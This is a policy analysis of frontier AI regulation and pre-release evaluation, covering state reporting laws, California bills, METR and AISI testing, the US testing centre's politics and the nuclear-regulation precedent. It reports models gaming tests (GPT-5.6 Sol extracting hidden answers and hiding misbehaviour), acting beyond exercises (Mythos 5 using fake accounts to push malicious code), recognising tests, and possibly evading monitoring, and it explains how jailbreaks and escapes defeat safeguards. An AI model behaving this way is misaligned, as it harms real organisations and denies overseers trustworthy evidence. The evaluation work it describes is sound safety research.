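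### What developers can leave out

These laws probably don't require a report on the hospital attack described earlier, in which a criminal tricked a model into writing a worm and a patient came to harm. The states require reports of "critical safety incidents", which include catastrophes and any loss of control of a model that hurts someone. One injured patient is far below the 50 casualties that make a catastrophe, and the criminal was in control of the model. The developer would have to report the same injury if the worm had come from an agent that escaped from its laboratory.

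An escape that injures nobody counts if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that simply escapes through a flaw in its sandbox may not have deceived anyone. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, by which time a warning is much less useful. These definitions are too narrow for a law meant to provide early evidence about risk. The states could easily fix this by requiring confidential reports of any serious escape or theft of weights, whether or not it hurt anyone.

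The larger gap concerns the quality of the safety framework, which the developer writes itself. A state can fine a large developer that promises an outside hacking test in its framework and then skips it, but not a rival for skipping a test it never promised. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep those promises modest. A developer can also weaken its framework and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the public might not learn of it until after the next release.

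The advocacy group ARI similarly argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments. Politics helps explain the lack of such a requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals stalled while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

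Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Policymakers do not yet know which detailed rules would work, so the law's first purpose is to produce evidence for better ones. Even so, they think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

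Their defence is persuasive for a first law, and it fits Ramakrishnan's emphasis on investigation, but it depends on the disclosures being checked. California currently receives mostly documents that developers write about themselves, and its law does not require anyone outside the company to examine a model.

### California's December bills

Two bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026 would go much further. Newsweek reports that AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address severe dangers both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to large developers, so a company could not choose a lenient one. State emergency officials could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

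SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses AI that speeds up AI research. Developers would publish independently verified monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate research.

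Both bills treat internal use as something the state should examine in its own right, and the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for doing so. SB 27 would bring back the accounting problem in a new form. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a developer could plausibly count the same work as risk reduction or as product development. Verifiers would need clear definitions before the monthly figures meant much. A draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years and could block parts of both bills.

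### Developers in other countries

New York's law applies to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and the EU's applies to models on its market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company that wants customers or offices in either place has good reason to comply.

Open releases are much harder to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that other companies, including DeepSeek in China, soon copied the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published its version, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's release, and let anyone download the weights. New York can threaten to fine a foreign developer that posts a dangerous model, but it may never collect if the developer has no American assets.

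In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that the structure of the global industry weakens traditional regulation of AI development. This is a serious objection to any law meant to keep a dangerous capability out of the world by controlling only domestic companies.

The objection that domestic rules help foreign rivals is weaker when the rules only require disclosure. Summarizing risk assessments takes a developer little time, so requiring it gives foreign rivals hardly any advantage, while a long wait for permission to release might give them a real one. Domestic rules also cover the companies that build the most capable models, so a government can use those companies' findings to anticipate what foreign models may soon be able to do. Officials can also test a foreign open model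 without its developer's cooperation, because the weights are public.

Lawsuits would not solve the problem either. A hospital harmed by a foreign model would face the same difficulty as the state, since a judgment against a company with no assets in the country may be worth nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, governments should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Those defences would probably need frontier models, so the safety of the companies that build those models would still matter.

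## What an evaluation before release can establish

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has finished training its model and lets an outside evaluator examine it before release. The evaluator has two weeks to find out whether the model can write a worm, would attack a network without being asked, or would let a criminal use prompts to get around its safeguards. How much the evaluator learns depends first on what the developer provides.

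### What the evaluator gets

Much of the public record comes from METR, an American research organisation that has tested frontier models since 2023, usually with the developer's cooperation. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied both the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with access to the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR reported in September 2026 that, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member.

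If the evaluator can test only the version of the model that customers will use, and that version refuses to write a computer worm, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model is able to write one. Other kinds of access provide different pieces of the missing information.

| What the developer provides | What the evaluator can find out |
|---|---|
| The version for customers | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and how easily the safeguards fail |
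| A version without safeguards | What a criminal would have after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it solved a task honestly, and whether it suspected a test |
| Internal records | How it behaved in months of real work, and whether the developer noticed its failures |
| Staff and time | What the records mean, and whether a better set-up would get more out of the model |

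Internal records matter because some failures are too rare to appear in two weeks of testing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth case only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

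An outsider with ten days of access would have had almost no chance of finding any of the four. Even Anthropic, which had all the records, missed one until it had to prepare the files for someone else.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag problems, in which it has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. A harder test uses a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the capture-the-flag problems and a significant improvement on the multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of the ranges, Cooling Tower, in three of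 its ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

The three successes prove that the model can carry out that attack. Ten failures prove much less, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. The successes were also against vulnerable simulated networks, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which a bank is probably more likely to have than a hospital.

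Evaluators cannot test a model by having it help build a real biological weapon, so they look for weaknesses that would stop it from being much use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. One reason is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. This kind of argument will not work for a model without those weaknesses.

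Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) concluded that the tasks could not provide an upper bound. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on mistakes it had seen, such as misread instructions, and partly on background trends and a little information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's assessment, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

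Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (by the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating as failure, Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If METR excludes those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

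An evaluator who looks only at scores may never notice that a model found the answers online. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that government testers read the transcripts of models attempting 40 hacking problems. They found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a problem by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had.

### How big a leap was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, and its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports one of these two claims more than the other.

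Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may simply have searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model may be better mainly at avoiding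 false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

Part of the original disagreement arose because some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Scores on several benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show a large difference between models. A regulator could easily make either mistake, by approving the April version based on tests of the early one, or by taking two near-perfect scores to mean that the models were equally capable.

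The vulnerability figures also exist only because Anthropic had let a limited group of partners use the model. A staged release can therefore be a kind of evaluation, provided someone records how much effort the partners put in.

### Tests of behaviour

A test of a model's hacking ability can also show whether it will hack without being told to. AISI got such a result without planning to when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag problem with internet access and the cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

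Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. If AISI had stopped after five runs, it would have had roughly a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Now suppose a better-behaved model gets through *n* runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is 5%. For large *n*, that is about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean runs, the bound is therefore about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

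Even that assumes the runs resemble real use and do not all depend on the same few situations. If an evaluator repeats ten scenarios a hundred times each, the thousand runs may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

Even a modest set of scenarios can show large differences between models. Suppose an evaluator tests two of a company's models in 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 8% of its runs and the other in 60%. The exact percentages may not carry over to other work, but chance would be unlikely to explain such a wide gap. An evaluator who had tested only the first model would badly misjudge the second, which is a reason to test individual models even under a law that regulates the company as a whole.

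### Attacks on safeguards

Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. They look for wording that gets a forbidden answer, or they hide malicious instructions in a web page that the model will read. Before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It still set the model's cyber safeguards to block more than usual temporarily, as an extra margin of safety.

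The 3/*n* rule is little help here, because attackers don't pick their wordings at random and don't stop when the evaluator does. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past the safeguards. An evaluator who tries 1,000 wordings has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. A criminal whose software tries a million is almost certain to find one, and once he posts it online, it works for everyone who copies it. A clean result therefore shows mainly that a given amount of skill and effort was not enough, so a report is of little use unless it states how skilled the testers were and how long they spent.

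Evaluators also need to know which safeguards they are testing. In some of the tests that Anthropic ran without the safeguards added to customers' versions, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The added safeguards may well make up for this, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

### The developer's own argument

No set of tests covers everything, so the developer has to argue from its results to a conclusion about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably limit the harm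 from several other kinds of misalignment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" and attributed the change to the hacking incidents.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would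 detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two weeks later, METR reported on a different part of the same document in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. However, it thought the models that Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's report had put them below that threshold. The data allowed reviewers to dispute one of the report's factual claims, whereas the written argument alone had allowed them to judge only that it was too weak to justify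 much confidence.

A review can also improve a developer's argument. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

The public sees less than the reviewers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the most internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not think OpenAI had misused that right, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

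A regulator would need the evidence itself and a list of what nobody tested. METR's evaluators had five tasks and ten business days to test Opus 5.5. In its September 2026 summary, METR was careful to state that they did not assess the model's alignment or whether it complied with Anthropic's own thresholds.

### What a result means when danger is rare

Even an accurate test can mislead if few models are dangerous. If 1% of 10,000 models were dangerous, a test that caught 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 575 models, of which only 80 would be dangerous. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

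| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 80 | 20 |
| Safe models | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 575 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. Of the 9,425 cleared models, 20 are dangerous, or about 0.2%.

That 0.2% is low mostly because so few models were dangerous before testing. If 20% were dangerous, a model cleared by the same test would have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a flagged model would have an 80% chance. The share of dangerous models presumably rises as models become more capable, so a regulator that keeps using the same test should be less reassured over time when it clears a model.

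The result also depends heavily on the test catching 80% of dangerous models. If it caught only 20%, a cleared model would have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 1% chance before testing.

### Why tests can understate the danger

A test may miss a dangerous model because the evaluator did not draw out its full abilities, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark of command-line work when it ran alone, and 91.9 when it could pass work to other agents, according to the trade publication R&D World. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0. Changing the set-up added almost four times as many points as changing the model. An evaluator with ten days has to guess at a good set-up, while criminals can spend months improving theirs.

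A model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in the hacking exercise than Mythos 5 had, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. The results fit either better training or the models recognising the test. If the models recognised the test, they could behave much worse after release. METR had already raised the concern that test awareness weakens evidence about alignment in its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic lists it as a limitation in its August report.

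If a model recognises when it is being tested, running more trials does not establish how often it will fail after release. A million runs without a failure would only put an upper limit on how often it fails in tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were quite obvious, which METR found somewhat reassuring because a developer that catches this would probably also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. On that view, a model that almost never cheated in tests could be well behaved or could be hiding its cheating, and evaluators could not tell which from the cheating rate alone. Records of real work inside the company would help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule out that models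 are learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Finally, the model people use in six months may not be the one the evaluator tested. Its developer may update it, and users will connect it to new tools. OpenAI ran new biological, cyber and self-improvement assessments on updated versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, two months after METR's evaluation. After an open release, anyone can train the model further without telling the evaluators.

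### What a regulator could rest a decision on

An evaluation can establish that a model is dangerous much more firmly than it can establish that the model is safe. If the model writes a working worm and spreads it across a realistic test network, a regulator doesn't need statistics to know that the model is capable of doing so.

Most warning signs, such as a high score on a virology exam, are less direct. In the invented example, a model flagged by one test has only a 14% chance of being dangerous, so the flag is a poor reason for a ban but a good reason to run a second test. If the second test were equally accurate and the two tests' errors were unrelated, a second flag would raise the chance to about 72%. Two hacking benchmarks built in the same way would not meet that condition, because whatever caused an error in one would probably cause an error in the other.

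To clear a model, the regulator has to rely on the narrower finding that a particular version, with particular tools, did not do certain things in a certain number of attempts. In 2026, METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. This is a reasonable basis for a decision while the tests are hard enough to reveal a model's limits, but METR's 38 tasks had already failed to reveal those of Mythos 5. When a model might be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards and monitoring. Most of the evidence about those is in the developer's files, so a regulator without access to them would have little evidence to use.

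An official can judge more easily whether an investigation was serious than whether a model is safe. The official can check whether the evaluators had both the version customers will get and one without safeguards, how many distinct situations they tried, whether they read the transcripts, and what the developer refused to show them. These checks are similar to the duty to investigate at the centre of Ramakrishnan's proposal, and they make it harder for a developer to satisfy the law with a test designed to find nothing.

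The amount of evidence a regulator requires should also depend on the kind of release. A regulator that wrongly clears a closed release can still have the model withdrawn, but it can't recall weights that have been published, so it should require much stronger evidence before an open release.

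## Government bodies as evaluators

An evaluator needs the developer's files, people who can understand them, and the freedom to report a bad result. A government body could have all three, but in December 2026 neither the American nor the British testing body had a legal right to the files, and the American one had stopped publishing its findings.

### What a government can bring to a test

A legislature can give a public body the power to demand access to a model, whereas a private evaluator needs either the developer's permission or a law that makes the developer hire an evaluator. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risk, demand access to it, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

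Governments also know things that private testers may not legally know. For example, to judge a model's explanation of how to get around a difficult step in making a nerve agent, a tester has to know what works, and governments keep much of that secret. In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Intelligence agencies also know of unpublished software flaws and attack methods. However, outsiders cannot check a secret test, and the developer may never learn why its model failed.

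Taxpayers fund a public evaluator, so it doesn't lose a client when it reports bad news. But if its access to models is voluntary, a developer may withdraw that access after harsh criticism. The evaluator therefore has some of the same reasons to soften its findings as an auditor that the developer pays.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US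 AI Policy*. By October 2026, the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the developers that let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and it could test in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies.

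The US centre for AI safety had very little money for evaluations. The Associated Press reported in November that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that pays for 40 people, or eight for each of the five developers. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been filling in.

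It is less clear who stopped the centre from publishing. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about "reports" that someone had directed it to stop, and asked them to let it publish again. His letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), doesn't confirm the reports. The Associated Press later stated as fact that publication had stopped, and added that in August Congress began asking why. Neither account identifies who gave the order.

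Almost all the evidence for what happened in the autumn comes from unnamed officials. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a White House official for the planned move. It also cites a senior Commerce official, who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

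These accounts broadly agree, so the reports of White House control are probably true. But they differ on whether staff would move or only report to someone new, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions. Kratsios and Cairncross are also the two officials Budd had written to. If the Commerce official is right about the date, they were already helping to run the centre when it stopped publishing.

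The change could help the centre. The White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. ABC News reports that others argue the change could bring more prominence and perhaps more funding. These arguments have some merit. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director can't easily make the people deciding about a release read its test results, and results they never read protect nobody. The risk is that people with a political stake in a launch would also decide which findings the public sees. A duty to publish would reduce that risk wherever the staff work.

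### How federal review worked in 2026

The clearest public document on federal review is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, decide which models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified test of hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The order doesn't name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

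Under the order, developers can ask whether a model is covered, help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. This early release may come well before the public one. The order also states that nothing in the section on model review authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so on paper a company can refuse.

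The framework that fills in the details is secret. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response was 132 pages, almost all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

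On 30 October, the government said it was withholding all of another 30 records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions, one of which protects internal deliberations, an odd reason to withhold a text that several companies may already have read. The public still doesn't know what score makes a model "covered" or what happens to a model that does badly.

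Two cases from the summer show more about how much choice developers had. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic spent weeks testing its safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations. On 12 June, soon after the launch, the government used export control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, but the government gave no specific reasons in its letter to the company.

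The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations, following government approval.

OpenAI's case looked more voluntary. In late June, the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that it had "shared"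 the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) goes further, saying the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies. The general release followed on 9 July, after the White House had reportedly cleared it, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

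No licensing law required OpenAI to wait for that clearance, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic's experience shows that taking part does not guarantee protection. A developer could legally refuse the review but not an export control order. The executive order's ban on licensing doesn't stop the government from using other laws. Both cases came before the 31 July framework, and without its text outsiders can't tell whether it made such orders less likely.

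Officials can also pressure a company without ordering it to do anything. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government. The executive order's review covers models, not research findings, but an agency needs no special power to make a request. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced restrictions on who could see the findings but no pause, so the companies apparently had some room to decline.

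The NSA may have had good reasons to ask, since publishing such weaknesses too early would help criminals. But it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can benefit from a weakness that few people know about. The agency once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use until somebody stole the tool that exploited it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm used that tool and disrupted hospitals across England. An agency with this history has valuable expertise for judging whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous, but its interests can differ from those of a hospital.

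### The British comparison

Britain's institute also began in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $80 million a year. It has no legal power to demand a model, and developers have refused to provide them. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Developers may find it easier to refuse Britain because it can't take an American model off the world market.

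Even so, the institute keeps publishing findings that developers would probably prefer to avoid. Four days after that report, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described one about OpenAI's newest model, which had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Mythos 5 had done much the same to a real project.

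On 1 December, the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The institute could hardly have run these tests without OpenAI's help, so it still had access to the company's models. Both models broke into Zero Energy, a new simulated corporate network whose design had been through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. The tests filled a gap in the institute's earlier evidence, because in the spring it had been unable to tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

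The British record is good evidence that a government body can be technically competent if it has enough money. It is weaker evidence that such a body can be independent. The institute is part of a ministry that also seeks AI investment. In February 2025, ministers changed its name from AI *Safety* Institute to AI *Security* Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Its legal position is no more secure than CAISI's. The government has so far let it publish, but a later minister could change that.

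### Capture by industry and direction by politicians

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Its staff may hope for jobs in the industry or depend on the companies for information. CAISI is exposed to this because the commerce secretary made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which gives it a reason to keep good relations with the companies. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. That support could mean the company wants rigorous tests or that it finds the present arrangement comfortable.

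Politicians might pressure a government evaluator to hide a bad result to help a friendly company, or to exaggerate one to punish a critic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Trump administration undermines trust in its oversight of AI by gutting agencies and being susceptible to outside interests.

Secrecy makes these problems hard to detect. Suppose the White House clears one company's model in two weeks and holds up a rival's for two months. Publishing the criteria and results would let the rival check whether officials treated both models alike. Without them, nobody outside can tell whether the delay came from a test result, lobbying or a grudge. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

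A fixed term would make it harder for a president to dismiss a director over an unwelcome finding, but it does little about capture unless the law also makes the director wait before taking a job with a developer. A compulsory levy on developers, at a rate set by law, can help with both problems, because politicians can't easily cut the evaluator's funding and no company can stop paying because it dislikes a result. Large developers will fund New York's new AI office in roughly this way.

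A duty to publish also works against both. The law could require a notice within, say, 30 days of each release, stating which version the evaluator tested, what access it had and what it concluded. The evaluator could leave out details that would help an attacker and give them to a legislative committee instead. The remaining safeguard is to have separate people promote an industry and judge its safety, as Congress tried to do with nuclear power.

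### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and making it safe. In 1961, the commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation.

The conflict became hard to ignore in the dispute over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if the normal coolant escapes. In tests on a small mock-up in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out without reaching the core. The commission issued interim standards and began public hearings on them in 1972. Researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the systems would work as well as the commission assumed. Critics concluded that the commission could not be trusted to judge reactors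 while it was trying to get them built.

In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It assigned safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress also protected the NRC's independence in other ways. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the law lets the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. Later laws require the companies it regulates to pay fees that cover most of its budget.

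The split did not change attitudes quickly. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. Many of the NRC's regulators had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. A new AI evaluator that inherited CAISI's staff might also inherit their habits.

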